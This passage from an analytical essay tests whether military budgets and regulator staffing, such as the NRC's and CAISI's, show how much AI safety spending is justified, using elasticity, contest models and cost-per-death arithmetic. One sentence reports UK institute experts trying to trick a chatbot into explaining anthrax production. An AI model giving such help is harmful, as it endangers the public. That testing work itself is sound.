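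That part of the argument is sound, but the earlier step, which infers what a government must believe from what it spends, is weak. One commenter called it a non sequitur, because the right ratio of spending on two causes need not match the ratio of the risks. Lee replied that a chief executive who hires Alice instead of Bob normally thinks Alice is better for the company, and that anyone who claims an exception should explain it. A gap of 8,000 to one does call for an explanation, but there are several plausible ones.

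One is that extra money might reduce the two risks at different rates. The elasticity of a risk is the percentage by which it falls when spending against it rises by 1%. For two equally harmful catastrophes, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to:

risk × elasticity ÷ spending

The best division of money makes this figure equal for both, which is the proportional rule for dividing a budget with elasticity in place of tractability. It follows that:

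AI spending ÷ military spending = (AI risk ÷ military risk) × (AI elasticity ÷ military elasticity)

Lee's conclusion holds only if the two elasticities are equal, as Lee acknowledges in a footnote. That is a strong assumption. At Lee's figures, 1% of military spending is $8 billion and 1% of AI safety spending is $1 million, so another $1 million for AI safety would have to cut AI risk by the same proportion as another $8 billion for the armed forces would cut military risk.

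The table repeats the calculation, assuming AI risk is less responsive to spending. The last two columns show how much AI safety spending would match an $800 billion military budget if the elasticities stayed the same as the field grew.

| Response of AI risk to spending, compared with military risk | AI risk that would justify $0.1 billion | Matching spending if AI risk is 2% | Matching spending if AI risk is 12% |
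|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.001% | $200 billion | $1,200 billion |
| 10 times weaker | 0.01% | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| 100 times weaker | 0.1% | $2 billion | $12 billion |

Lee's main complaint still holds after these changes. Even if AI risk is 100 times less responsive to money than military risk, a budget of $0.1 billion makes sense only for a risk of 0.1%, about a twentieth of the lowest median that Lee cites. The budget would fit a 2% risk only if AI risk were 2,000 times less responsive, and a 12% risk only if it were 12,000 times less responsive.

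But the size of the increase that Lee's argument supports depends heavily on the assumed risk and the estimate of current spending. At a 2% risk, the matching budget falls from $200 billion to $2 billion. The middle estimate of the field's current spending is about $1 billion a year and the high estimate is $3 billion, so the same argument could support spending 200 times as much, twice as much or no more than now. Military budgets can't settle which is right, because they don't show how spending affects AI risk.

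Lee defends the assumption by appealing to uncertainty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that spending 10% more on AI safety would cut the risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 5% even if the money would otherwise achieve nothing. The averaging is correct, and it makes pessimism somewhat harder to defend. In the simplest case, someone who thinks AI risk is 100 times less responsive to spending than military risk must be 99% sure that extra money is useless.

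However, the 50% is Lee's own guess, and it concerns a 10% increase, which is $10 million at Lee's figures. The next $100 billion would probably achieve less per dollar, because a field that grew a thousandfold would run short of capable people and promising projects.

Lee's ratio of 8,000 also compares an American military budget with a worldwide total for AI safety. The ratio is larger if both figures are American or both are worldwide. The US military budget is 80,000 times the $10 million that Lee gives for the US government's AI Safety Institute. SIPRI's total for worldwide military spending in 2025 is at least 14,000 times the $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion that Lee cites for AI safety worldwide. These larger ratios seem to strengthen the letter, but the worldwide AI safety total includes gifts from private donors, which don't show what policymakers believe.

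The numbers have also changed since Lee wrote. With American military spending of $954 billion and AI safety spending of $1 billion, the implied AI risk rises from 0.001% to about 0.008%. If the elasticities are equal, that is still far below the forecasts. If AI risk is 100 times less responsive to spending, the implied risk becomes 0.8%, which is within a factor of three of the 2.13% median.

### Whether anyone knows what to buy

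In the comments on the letter, one reader asked what the money would pay for. An army can buy more of what it has and research better equipment, but the reader couldn't see how to buy AI safety in the same way. Lee admitted not knowing, but argued that this was a poor reason to spend little.

Lee's example was a country with a large army whose enemies are building swarms of drones that can cheaply destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers. Some experts think the country is doomed. Others suggest lasers, but critics point out that these wouldn't work if the enemy attacked in bad weather. Every defence fails in tests. Lee thought the country should still spend about as much on its military as before and explore every possibility, even though nobody knows how to stop the drones.

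The reader replied that a sensible official would look for competent people, ask for their recommendations and fund the best ones, and that money by itself would not produce anti-drone technology. Lee answered that the first people who studied biology had no idea what modern medicine would look like, but their work was still valuable. The reader did not object to continuing the search, but said that none of this "translates into a budget", which requires concrete plans.

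Both have a point. Lee is right that research is most needed when nobody has a solution. But the country in the example already has a large budget, so it can pay for anti-drone research by buying fewer of the tanks that the drones have made useless. It also has laboratories, test ranges and officers whose job is to buy equipment. The AI safety field would have to develop much of this as it grew. The example is therefore a better argument for a serious research programme, followed by large purchases once something works, than for a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars from the start.

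NATO and Ukraine have responded to real drones in roughly this way. In November 2025 NATO announced a joint programme whose first competition would be for new products to counter drones, strengthen air defence and protect communications at the front. The winners would receive money to demonstrate their products, and member states could then adopt the promising ones. The organisers needed a way to tell whether a product worked, but they didn't need to know the solution in advance. Testing is harder in AI safety, because a safeguard that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

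When pressed, Lee gave a rough list of what governments could spend money on. They could pay AI companies to improve their computer security and to adopt promising but expensive safety methods. They could fund university research and teach the public about the risk, though Lee worried that experts disagree about what to teach. They could also set money aside in case they ever had to shut AI systems down suddenly, and use it to compensate people who lost their jobs and to buy businesses that depended on AI.

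The last item shows how AI safety could cost as much as an army without employing many researchers. Compensating an economy that relied on AI might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while the research programme remained a small part of the total. Most of the budget would then go to things people don't usually call AI safety work.

Another commenter worried that the money would do harm, because government spending on AI tends to speed up its development. Lee replied that if the letter led to another $1 billion for alignment and another $1 billion for making AI more capable, alignment funding would rise by 500% to 1,000% and capabilities funding by less than 1%. This is a good answer if safety depends on the ratio of the two. It is weaker if an alarmed government starts a large AI project of its own, because the two increases would then be unequal.

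### What the size of an army measures

Armies are large partly because other armies are large. Economists model this as a contest, in which rivals spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of university lecture notes, applies these models to nations as well as individuals. The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock.

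Suppose two equally strong countries want a province worth 100 to either of them, and each country's chance of getting it equals its share of their combined military spending. If the first country spends a and the second spends b, the first can expect a net gain of:

100 × a ÷ (a + b) − a

If both spend 1, each has an even chance of getting the province and an expected gain of 49. But the first country can do better by spending 9, which gives it a 90% chance and an expected gain of 81. The second country's best reply is to spend 21, and the first country's best reply to that is about 25. They soon settle at 25 each, where neither can gain by changing its spending alone. Each again has an even chance, but its expected gain has fallen from 49 to 25.

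Spending depends on both the value of the prize and the number of rivals. If the province is worth 200, each country spends 50. Missing Chapters, an online text, gives the total spending of n equal rivals as the value of the prize multiplied by (n − 1) ÷ n. For a prize worth 100, two rivals spend 50 between them, three spend about 67 and ten spend 90.

Military spending also depends on how evenly the rivals are matched. If there are again two countries, but one gets only a tenth as much military strength from each dollar, each spends about 8 in equilibrium instead of 25. The weaker country spends less because it is unlikely to win, and the stronger one because it can probably win without spending much. The province is worth as much as before, but someone who judged its importance from the military budgets would think it had lost two thirds of its value.

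Real budgets show the same kind of rivalry. SIPRI attributes most of Algeria's and Morocco's military spending to long-standing tensions between them. In 2025 Algeria's spending rose by 11% and Morocco's by 6.6%. After India and Pakistan fought in May of that year, their annual spending also rose, by 8.9% and 11% respectively. To the extent that each side's increase offsets the other's, people in all four countries have paid more without becoming safer.

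Most AI safety work has no opponent who responds in this way. When a laboratory hires someone to study how models work, no enemy tries to make them harder to understand. Work against misuse is more like a contest, because people who want a chatbot's help with a cyberattack will look for ways around each new safeguard. Competition between AI companies can also undo some safety gains if a company uses a better safeguard as a reason to release a more dangerous model. But there is no general reason for AI safety spending to escalate to the level of military spending. If every country halved its military spending, AI safety would look twice as well funded by comparison, even though nothing about AI had changed.

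The model leaves out deterrence, one of the main reasons for having an army. In Tullock's contest someone always wins the province, but two real armies may deter each other from attacking. An army that never fights can be well worth its cost if it prevents an invasion. In another kind of contest model, success depends on the difference between the two sides' forces instead of their ratio, and both sides may spend nothing and remain at peace. Nobody can observe the wars that deterrence has prevented, so it is hard to know how much of the world's military spending is wasteful.

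Budgets and troop numbers also depend on how a country organises its forces. NATO estimates that 27% of American defence spending in 2025 went on pay and pensions, including those of civilian staff. That share of SIPRI's total is about $260 billion, or 260 times the cost of AI safety. This is a fairer comparison than the 950 times for total spending, because the AI safety estimate is almost entirely the cost of employing people, though the military figure also includes pensions for retired people.

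The split between people and equipment in military budgets can change quickly. According to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the average NATO member spent 13% of its defence budget on equipment and related research in 2014 and nearly 32% in 2025. The share for personnel fell from almost 60% to 35%. A comparison based on troop numbers would miss most of the money members now spend on aircraft, missiles and ships.

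Conscription makes comparisons by headcount and by budget differ even more. Türkiye, which has conscription, has about three times as many military personnel as Britain, which doesn't, but spends only a third as much. Türkiye therefore spends about $81,000 per person and Britain $706,000. Differences in wages and equipment explain some of the gap, but a government that can order young men to serve can also pay them less than it would need to attract them. AI safety organisations have to attract staff, often in competition with AI companies that pay far more.

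Domestic politics affects the totals too. One commenter on Lee's letter said that military spending preserves the status quo and rewards politicians' constituents, while spending on AI safety serves no obvious political goal. It may be much easier in a democracy to agree on another dollar for the armed forces, even if nobody believes that military risk is 8,000 times greater. Lee agreed, and noted that some military contractors deliberately hire people in several states. Our World in Data warns that military spending also depends on a country's traditions, borders and relations with its neighbours, and on the political role of its army.

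Governments also have some freedom in what they count as military spending. In 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related purposes by 2035, with up to 1.5% of GDP allowed for the related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure. SIPRI warns that the vague boundary encourages creative accounting, and cites reports that Italy tried to include the cost of building a bridge to Sicily.

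### Military research

AI safety work is more like military research than like infantry or fuel. NATO's defence spending figures include research projects that never lead to equipment, which makes the comparison fairer to a field in which many ideas will fail. But NATO doesn't publish a separate total for research. It combines research on major equipment with purchases of that equipment, and puts other research in a category that also includes fuel and ammunition.

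For a rough comparison, the US Department of Defense's request to Congress for fiscal year 2025 included about $143 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation. About $17 billion of this was for science and technology, which runs from basic research to early demonstrations of new equipment. Much of the rest was for developing and testing particular weapons.

These figures are requests, not final spending. They greatly reduce the contrast. The whole American military budget is about 950 times as large as worldwide spending on AI safety, while the research and development request is about 143 times as large and the science and technology part is only about 17 times as large. That last ratio falls to 6 with the high estimate for AI safety and rises to 57 with the low one.

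Neither research figure matches AI safety exactly. AI safety includes early research, but researchers also test finished models, much as engineers test a new aircraft. The fairest ratio for technical work is probably between 17 and 143. Governance work is more like arms-control diplomacy or the work of a defence ministry's policy staff than the research in either figure. Some military research on making AI systems reliable might also belong in the broad count of AI safety, so a careful comparison would avoid counting it on both sides.

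Military research spending is therefore a much better comparison than troop numbers for judging the size of a research effort. It is still a poor guide to how large AI safety should be, because rivalry between countries affects military research as well as armies. When one country develops a radar that can detect stealth aircraft, it makes its rival's earlier research less valuable and gives the rival a reason to spend more.

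### What states spend on a threat they believe in

Military budgets are better evidence of what governments can afford when they take a threat seriously. Ukraine spent an estimated $84.1 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to SIPRI. This was 40% of its GDP, 63% of all government spending, and 16 times as much as in 2016 in real terms. Ukraine could not have done this alone, since other countries gave or lent it $52.2 billion for its state budget that year.

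Countries that are not at war have also made large changes to fund their militaries. In 2025, Germany exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from its debt brake, a rule that limits government borrowing. Its military spending rose 24% that year, and Spain's rose 50%. Britain has cut foreign aid to help pay for its forces. SIPRI links the worldwide increases in military spending to rearmament and a growing sense of insecurity.

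AI safety is very cheap by these standards, and governments could clearly afford a much larger field. World military spending rose by 2.9% in real terms in 2025. This was the smallest increase since 2021, but it came to about $80 billion, or 80 times what the world spends on AI safety. NATO's members have a combined GDP of about $59 trillion. If they set aside 0.01% of it for AI safety, they would raise $5.9 billion a year, nearly twice the high estimate of what the whole field now spends.

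The same record suggests that governments respond less to warnings than to attacks. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and NATO's members agreed that year to aim for military spending of 2% of GDP within a decade. By 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, spending by the European members and Canada had risen only from 1.40% of their combined GDP to 1.63%. NATO's estimate for 2025 was 2.27%, which would mean the share rose nearly three times as much in those three years as in the previous eight.

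Even determined governments can take years to spend money they have approved. Between 2022 and 2025, the US Congress gave the Department of Defense $127 billion in extra funds to support Ukraine. By the end of 2025, according to SIPRI, the department had paid out only $65.1 billion, although it already had contracts with arms manufacturers and a large staff to manage the purchases.

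## Comparing AI safety with government agencies

Agencies that regulate dangerous technology resemble AI safety more closely than armies do. Reactors, aircraft and medicines do most of their harm by accident, and rival countries don't spend more in response when a regulator hires inspectors, as they may when an army grows. The table lists five American agencies and the main public bodies for AI.

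| Body | Main work | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic control, aviation safety | About 45,000 | About $20 billion |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Approving medicines, inspecting factories | About 19,000 | About $7 billion |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Licensing and inspecting nuclear plants | 2,802 posts | $971 million |
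| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Countering weapons of mass destruction | About 2,000 | Several Pentagon accounts |
| Chemical Safety Board | Investigating chemical accidents | About 50 | About $14 million |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the EU's AI Act, promoting AI | More than 125 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing AI models, research | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million ($88 million) |
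| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Testing AI models, standards | 10 in McAleese's 2025 count | About $11 million |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating federal policy on AI | Four named leaders | None announced |

The totals for the aviation, drug, weapons and chemical agencies are rounded figures for 2024, before the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. The FDA was due to lose about 3,500 jobs under a plan that the American health department announced in March 2025.

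The NRC's figure is newer, but it is a planned staffing level, not a count of actual staff. NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists 2,802 full-time posts for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. According to NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, 357 people had left by the end of June and 72 had joined. Many of the newcomers were probably students, since 55 people joined between April and June, when the agency also took on about 50 summer interns. The agency expected to fill the equivalent of about 2,450 full-time posts over the year, an eighth fewer than planned. It has requested 2,606 posts for 2027, which is 7% below the 2026 plan but more than it expected to fill that year.

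Members of Congress put CAISI's budget at $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Gates and Szakal (2026) put it at $11 million in *NIST Budget Update*, and IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million. The NRC spends about $347,000 per post, including contracts, and at that rate $11 million would pay for 32 people. McAleese's count of ten was therefore probably too low for 2026, unless CAISI spends most of its money on contractors and computing.

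CAISI's budget may soon grow. Gates and Szakal report that the administration wants to give it $28 million in 2027, while cutting laboratory funding at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from $844 million to $729 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

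Not all of this money is for safety. NIST (2026) lists five areas of work for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the last two clearly belong to AI safety. But CAISI's total also leaves out relevant work elsewhere in government. The *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office (2026) notes that an executive order in June 2026 gave instructions to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The senator was writing about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. If the reports were right, outsiders would learn less from CAISI even with a larger staff and budget.

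The British AI Security Institute is much larger. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team dedicated to understanding the risks of advanced AI. It has at least 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, then turning to their own algorithm when the chatbot refused.

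The EU AI Office has a similar number of staff but does a wider range of work. When it opened in 2024, two of its five units dealt with regulation and safety, and the other three promoted research, innovation and useful applications.

The Super Intelligence Force is more like a committee than an agency. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), tasks the force with keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests, but gives it no staff or budget. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the group has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI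 and consider what the government should do about them. All four leaders have other jobs, so until the force hires people, it adds almost nothing to a headcount.

### What the staff do

On these figures, the NRC has 280 times as many people as CAISI but only 88 times as much money. Neither ratio is a good measure of how seriously the government takes the two technologies, because the NRC does many jobs that CAISI doesn't. The table divides the NRC's 2026 posts by the agency's own budget categories.

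| NRC work | Posts | Nearest public work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing operating reactors | 485 | Enforcement by the EU AI Office |
| Licensing work on operating reactors | 325 | None in Britain or the United States |
| New reactors | 317 | Testing models before release, with no power to refuse a licence |
| Research on operating reactors | 99 | Much of the UK AI Security Institute's work |
| Responding to events at reactors | 51 | Still under review in the United States |
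| Writing rules for operating reactors | 30 | The EU's code of practice, CAISI's guidelines |
| Management, training and other work on operating reactors | 390 | Part of each institute's own staff |
| Nuclear materials and waste | 463 | None |
| Corporate support and the inspector general | 642 | Mostly supplied by parent departments |

Almost a quarter of the NRC's posts are for corporate support and the inspector general, who audits the agency. An independent agency needs its own payroll, computers and lawyers. CAISI sits inside NIST, and the British institute sits inside a government department, so their staff totals leave out many of the people who do this work for them. A fair comparison would subtract these posts from the NRC's total or add a share of the parent bodies' support staff to the institutes' totals.

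Comparing one function at a time can give a different result. In research, public bodies for AI are not obviously small beside the nuclear regulator. The NRC has 99 posts for research on operating reactors, about as many as the British institute has technical staff. The NRC's research covers subjects such as fire, ageing materials and human error, and it can draw on decades of operating experience.

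The larger gap is in functions that hardly exist for AI. The NRC has dedicated staff to respond when something goes wrong at a reactor, and an operations centre at its headquarters. Townhall reports that the Super Intelligence Force will review how agencies find out about AI breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend improvements. Doubling the number of researchers at CAISI would do little to fill that gap.

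The way a country organises its services can greatly affect the size of an agency such as the FAA. The FAA's staff include about 14,000 air traffic controllers, along with the technicians who maintain radars and radios. The part of the agency that certifies aircraft and supervises airlines has only about 7,500 people. In 1996 Canada transferred air traffic control from the government to a private non-profit company. If the United States did the same, the FAA would become much smaller, even if the same controllers kept doing the same work.

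The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also carries out operations, such as helping other countries secure dangerous materials. The closest equivalent in AI safety is protecting model files and preventing misuse. The Chemical Safety Board is more like CAISI. It investigates and makes recommendations but cannot fine companies or write regulations, and its budget is only slightly larger than CAISI's. Using the NRC as the normal size for a safety body requires a reason for not using the Chemical Safety Board, which also deals with a hazardous industry.

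All these totals also leave out the safety staff who work for companies. In aviation, these staff include airline mechanics and the manufacturers' engineers, some of whom the FAA authorises to check designs on its behalf. In nuclear power, the owners remain responsible for safety and must correct every violation, and the industry has its own safety organisation. Federal inspectors provide a second check, and an NRC employee said in a CNN report, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

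Leaving out company staff can make AI safety look too large. The middle count of the AI safety field, 3,000 people worldwide, is slightly larger than the NRC's budgeted staff. But the 3,000 include company employees, academics and fellows, while the NRC's total includes only its own employees. There are two better pairings:

- a regulator with a government AI institute
- everyone who works on nuclear safety with the whole AI safety field

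The second pairing requires an estimate of safety staff at nuclear plants. The United States has about 55 nuclear sites, each typically employing 500 to 800 people, for a total of roughly 27,000 to 44,000. If one in five works mainly on safety or security, that is about 5,500 to 9,000 people. Adding the NRC gives about 8,000 to 12,000, roughly three to four times the world's AI safety field. The one in five is a guess, and safety staff are as hard to define at a nuclear plant as at an AI company, because a good reactor operator is also doing safety work. Still, this comparison is fairer than 280 to one or an apparent tie.

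### Inspectors per reactor and evaluators per developer

Dividing the staff by the number of things they supervise removes another distortion, because a country with more reactors needs more inspectors. The NRC's oversight programme covers 95 reactors. These include Palisades in Michigan, which had yet to restart, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

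The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at each plant, who watch its daily operation and can respond quickly to an accident. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, treats two per plant as the minimum. At two per plant, about 55 plants would have some 110 resident inspectors.

The calculation for AI requires more assumptions. Suppose five frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) each release four major models a year, or 20 in total. CAISI has between 10 and 32 people, depending on whether one uses McAleese's count or the estimate from its budget. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models from the same companies, has about 100 technical staff.

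| Staff | Number | Per reactor | Per developer | Per major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All NRC posts | 2,802 | 29 | | |
| NRC posts for operating reactors | 1,380 | 15 | | |
| NRC posts for overseeing those reactors | 485 | 5 | | |
| Resident inspectors | 110 | 1.2 | | |
| CAISI | 10 to 32 | | 2 to 6 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| CAISI and the UK institute's technical staff | 110 to 132 | | 22 to 26 | 5.5 to 6.6 |

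These figures could make AI oversight look either better or worse staffed than nuclear oversight, but neither comparison is between similar kinds of work. AI has more than 20 times as many government evaluators per developer as nuclear power has resident inspectors per reactor. The NRC has about 60 times as many posts per reactor as CAISI has employees per major release.

The most reasonable comparison is probably between the 15 posts per operating reactor and the number of evaluators per release. The 15 posts cover licensing, inspection, research and technical support, but not new reactors, waste or corporate support. On that basis, the United States has 9 to 29 times as many officials per reactor as evaluators per release. Including the British evaluators lowers the ratio to between two and three.

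A reactor and a model release are still very different units to compare. An old reactor changes slowly, so inspectors can use what they learned last year. Each new model may have abilities that the previous one lacked, so testing it is closer to reviewing a new reactor design. The NRC now aims to decide on reactor applications within 12 or 18 months, while an AI institute may have only a few weeks with a model before the company releases it. If developers release twice as many models and the institutes hire nobody, the number of evaluators per release halves, although some of the extra models may be minor updates.

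The amount of direct inspection is also much smaller than the NRC's staff total suggests. King gives the baseline inspection programme as 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, which is roughly one person's working year. The NRC has about 51 posts for each site, but most of them involve licensing equipment, studying accidents, regulating other facilities or otherwise supporting the agency. A campaigner who wanted "as much inspection as a nuclear plant" could therefore be asking for about one full-time inspector or about 51 staff.

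The NRC is reducing even this one person-year of inspection. In March 2026 the Commission voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, would cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. That would leave about 1,250 hours at the typical site. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors, who will take over some of the work of visiting teams.

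King justifies the cut by citing the industry's safety record. Events that could have led to serious reactor damage have become about 60% less frequent over 25 years. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years of the programme, although they rose slightly towards the end. Since 2015, inspectors have made about 70% fewer findings of more than very low safety significance than from 2000 to 2014.

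This record is some evidence that the plants have become safer, but it is less clear that they need fewer inspectors. Inspection may be one reason for the improvement, and owners who expect fewer visits may become less careful. Congress and the president had also told the NRC to reduce the burden on plants, so the new total is partly a political choice.

AI institutes don't have even this imperfect record. They have no 25-year series of near misses collected under stable definitions, and a model that passes this year's tests may be replaced within months. Nobody can currently use changes in the accident rate to judge whether there are too many or too few evaluators.

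Headcounts also leave out legal powers. The NRC can refuse a licence, enter a plant, issue orders and impose fines. The American and British AI institutes mostly depend on companies to let them test models, and cannot stop a release. The EU AI Office has more authority because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. One evaluator who can delay a release may do more for safety than several who can only report concerns to the company.

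If the United States nevertheless gave each major release the 15 posts that the NRC has for each operating reactor, 20 releases a year would require about 290 people and cost about $100 million at the NRC's average cost per post. That is close to Obernolte's figure for CAISI, but only by coincidence, because the number of releases is an assumption. With 40 releases, the cost would double. The calculation still shows that nuclear-style staffing for frontier models would require an agency about a tenth the size of the NRC and many times larger than CAISI is today.

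### Who pays

Much of the NRC's budget comes from the companies it regulates. The law requires it to collect fees that cover roughly its whole budget, except for certain activities that taxpayers fund. Of the $971.5 million budget for 2026, $818.9 million was to come from fees and $152.6 million from taxpayers.

The NRC charges two main kinds of fee. A company pays by the hour for inspections and for work it requests, such as reviewing a change to its licence. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts the hourly rate at $337 from August 2026, so a 1,000-hour review costs $337,000. Each company also pays an annual fee for shared costs, such as most research and rule-making. This is about $5.6 million per power reactor, or $5.9 million with the charge for spent fuel.

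The taxpayers' share of each budget is the relevant figure for comparing how much governments spend on two risks. American taxpayers contribute about 14 times as much to the NRC as to CAISI, while the NRC's full budget is 88 times CAISI's. The full budget is a better measure of how much society spends on safety, since an inspector does the same work whoever pays her. The FDA also gets nearly half its money from industry, and taxes on air tickets and fuel pay for much of the FAA.

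Fees also help explain why some agencies are large. A regulator that charges for each review can add staff as applications increase without taking money from schools or hospitals, although Congress still has to approve its budget. But relying on fees can also make a regulator shrink. King notes that 13 American reactors have closed since 2000, while only four have opened or restarted. When a reactor closes, the NRC must cut its shared costs or divide them among fewer owners, who then have more reason to lobby for a smaller agency. Since October 2026, fixed caps have also limited what the NRC can charge for some reviews.

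Taxpayers fund the NRC's preparations for new kinds of reactor, because it would be unfair or impossible to charge companies that don't yet have a licence. That work will cost $14.7 million in 2027 if Congress approves the request, slightly more than CAISI's whole budget for 2026. CAISI is at a similar stage. It tests a new technology and develops standards, but the US doesn't license frontier models, so there are no licence holders to charge.

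If Congress created such a licence, developers could easily pay for the regulator. If five developers split a budget of $100 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million. The full $100 million is about 0.014% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on capital in 2026.

### Whether public budgets follow need

Using the size of government agencies to judge whether AI safety is neglected assumes that governments spend more on larger problems. If they do, other agencies' budgets would give a rough idea of what a risk of a given size usually receives. A small budget for AI could then mean either that AI is a small risk or that governments have overlooked it. The assumption can be tested on problems whose size and funding have both been measured.

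Medical research is one of the best fields for comparing spending with harm, because deaths and disability are much easier to count than future AI disasters. *The relation between funding by the National Institutes of Health and the burden of disease* (1999), by Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe, covers 29 diseases and conditions. It compares what the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, spent on each in 1996 with six measures of the harm each caused. The measures were new cases, existing cases, deaths, years of life lost, days in hospital, and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine early death with years spent in poor health.

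The results depended on the measure of harm. Funding had no significant relationship with new cases, existing cases or days in hospital. It was weakly correlated with deaths (0.40) and years of life lost (0.42), and most strongly correlated with DALYs (0.62). A correlation of 1 means that funding rises in a perfectly straight line with harm, and 0 means that there is no such pattern. Differences in DALYs accounted for 38% of the variation in funding (0.62 squared). AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more funding than their burden predicted, while chronic lung disease, conditions around birth and stomach ulcers received less.

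Leslie Gillum and colleagues repeated the comparison using 2006 funding in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011). They again found only a modest relationship between funding and the burden of disease, and it had not improved over the decade.

NIH may still have spent its money well. A disease can cause great suffering but offer scientists few promising leads, and another can become less harmful because earlier research succeeded. Researchers may also learn something about common diseases by finding a cure for a rare one. The best budget would depend on what the next dollar could achieve, as it does in AI safety, so a budget that matched disease burden perfectly would be a bad sign. But whatever the reasons for the mismatch, the amount NIH spent on a disease was at best a rough guide to how much harm the disease did.

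Matching spending to risk should also be relatively easy for NIH, because it chooses among similar problems and Congress, doctors and patients can all see the death rates. The NRC and CAISI work on different hazards under different laws, and one of those hazards has few past accidents to study. There is little reason to expect their budgets to match the risks more closely than NIH's does.

Governments can also spend too much. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They then asked how many attacks the extra measures would have to prevent to be worth the money.

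Their method uses three quantities:

attacks needed each year = extra spending ÷ (loss from one attack × share of the risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart assumed that the new measures removed 45% of the risk that would exist with no security at all, an assumption they considered generous. One of their examples was a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. They put the loss from a successful attack at $100 million, including deaths priced at the value of a statistical life. The new measures would then break even only if terrorists would otherwise carry out 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. Since nothing close to this had happened before 2001, they concluded that the extra spending was excessive.

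The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the attack. By the same formula, if an attack would cause $200 billion in losses, roughly the scale of September 2001, the spending breaks even if it prevents one every 14 months. If the loss would be $5 trillion, as from a nuclear bomb in a large city, it breaks even if it prevents one every 30 years. Somebody who thinks terrorists would otherwise destroy a city once a generation can therefore accept the arithmetic and still defend the budget. Mueller and Stewart think such attacks are far less likely than officials imply, and accuse officials of concentrating on the worst case and neglecting its probability.

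Critics of AI safety often make a similar complaint, and its defenders give a similar reply. With both terrorism and AI, a small chance of a huge loss can dominate the calculation, and people disagree most about how likely that loss is. The homeland security budget reflects officials' fears about terrorism after one terrible attack, so it can't settle that disagreement for AI.

The same budget shows how a poor comparator can distort the apparent gap. AI safety's $1 billion a year is a seventy-fifth of the extra $75 billion for homeland security. If homeland security should have received only a tenth of that, the fair comparison would be with $7.5 billion, and AI safety would receive about a seventh as much. If Mueller and Stewart's critics are right that the money prevented something far worse, the 75-to-1 ratio stands. The comparison therefore depends on which side of that dispute is right.

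As with armies, the ratio can change even when nothing about AI has changed. The NRC expected to use about an eighth fewer full-time-equivalent staff in 2026 than in 2025, although the number of reactors it supervised barely changed.

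## Estimating how much spending the risk would justify

The right amount to spend on AI safety has to be estimated from the risk itself rather than from the budgets of armies and regulators, which also depend on rivalry, fees and politics. Governments have standard figures for the value of the lives at stake, but estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary enormously, and hardly anyone has evidence on how much spending would lower it.

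### What people will pay to avoid a small risk of death

Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average it would prevent ten deaths, though nobody can know whose. If each person would pay $1,000 for it, the total would be $100 million, or $10 million for each death prevented. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, and it would be absurd to treat it as the price of a particular person's life.

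Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they do pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

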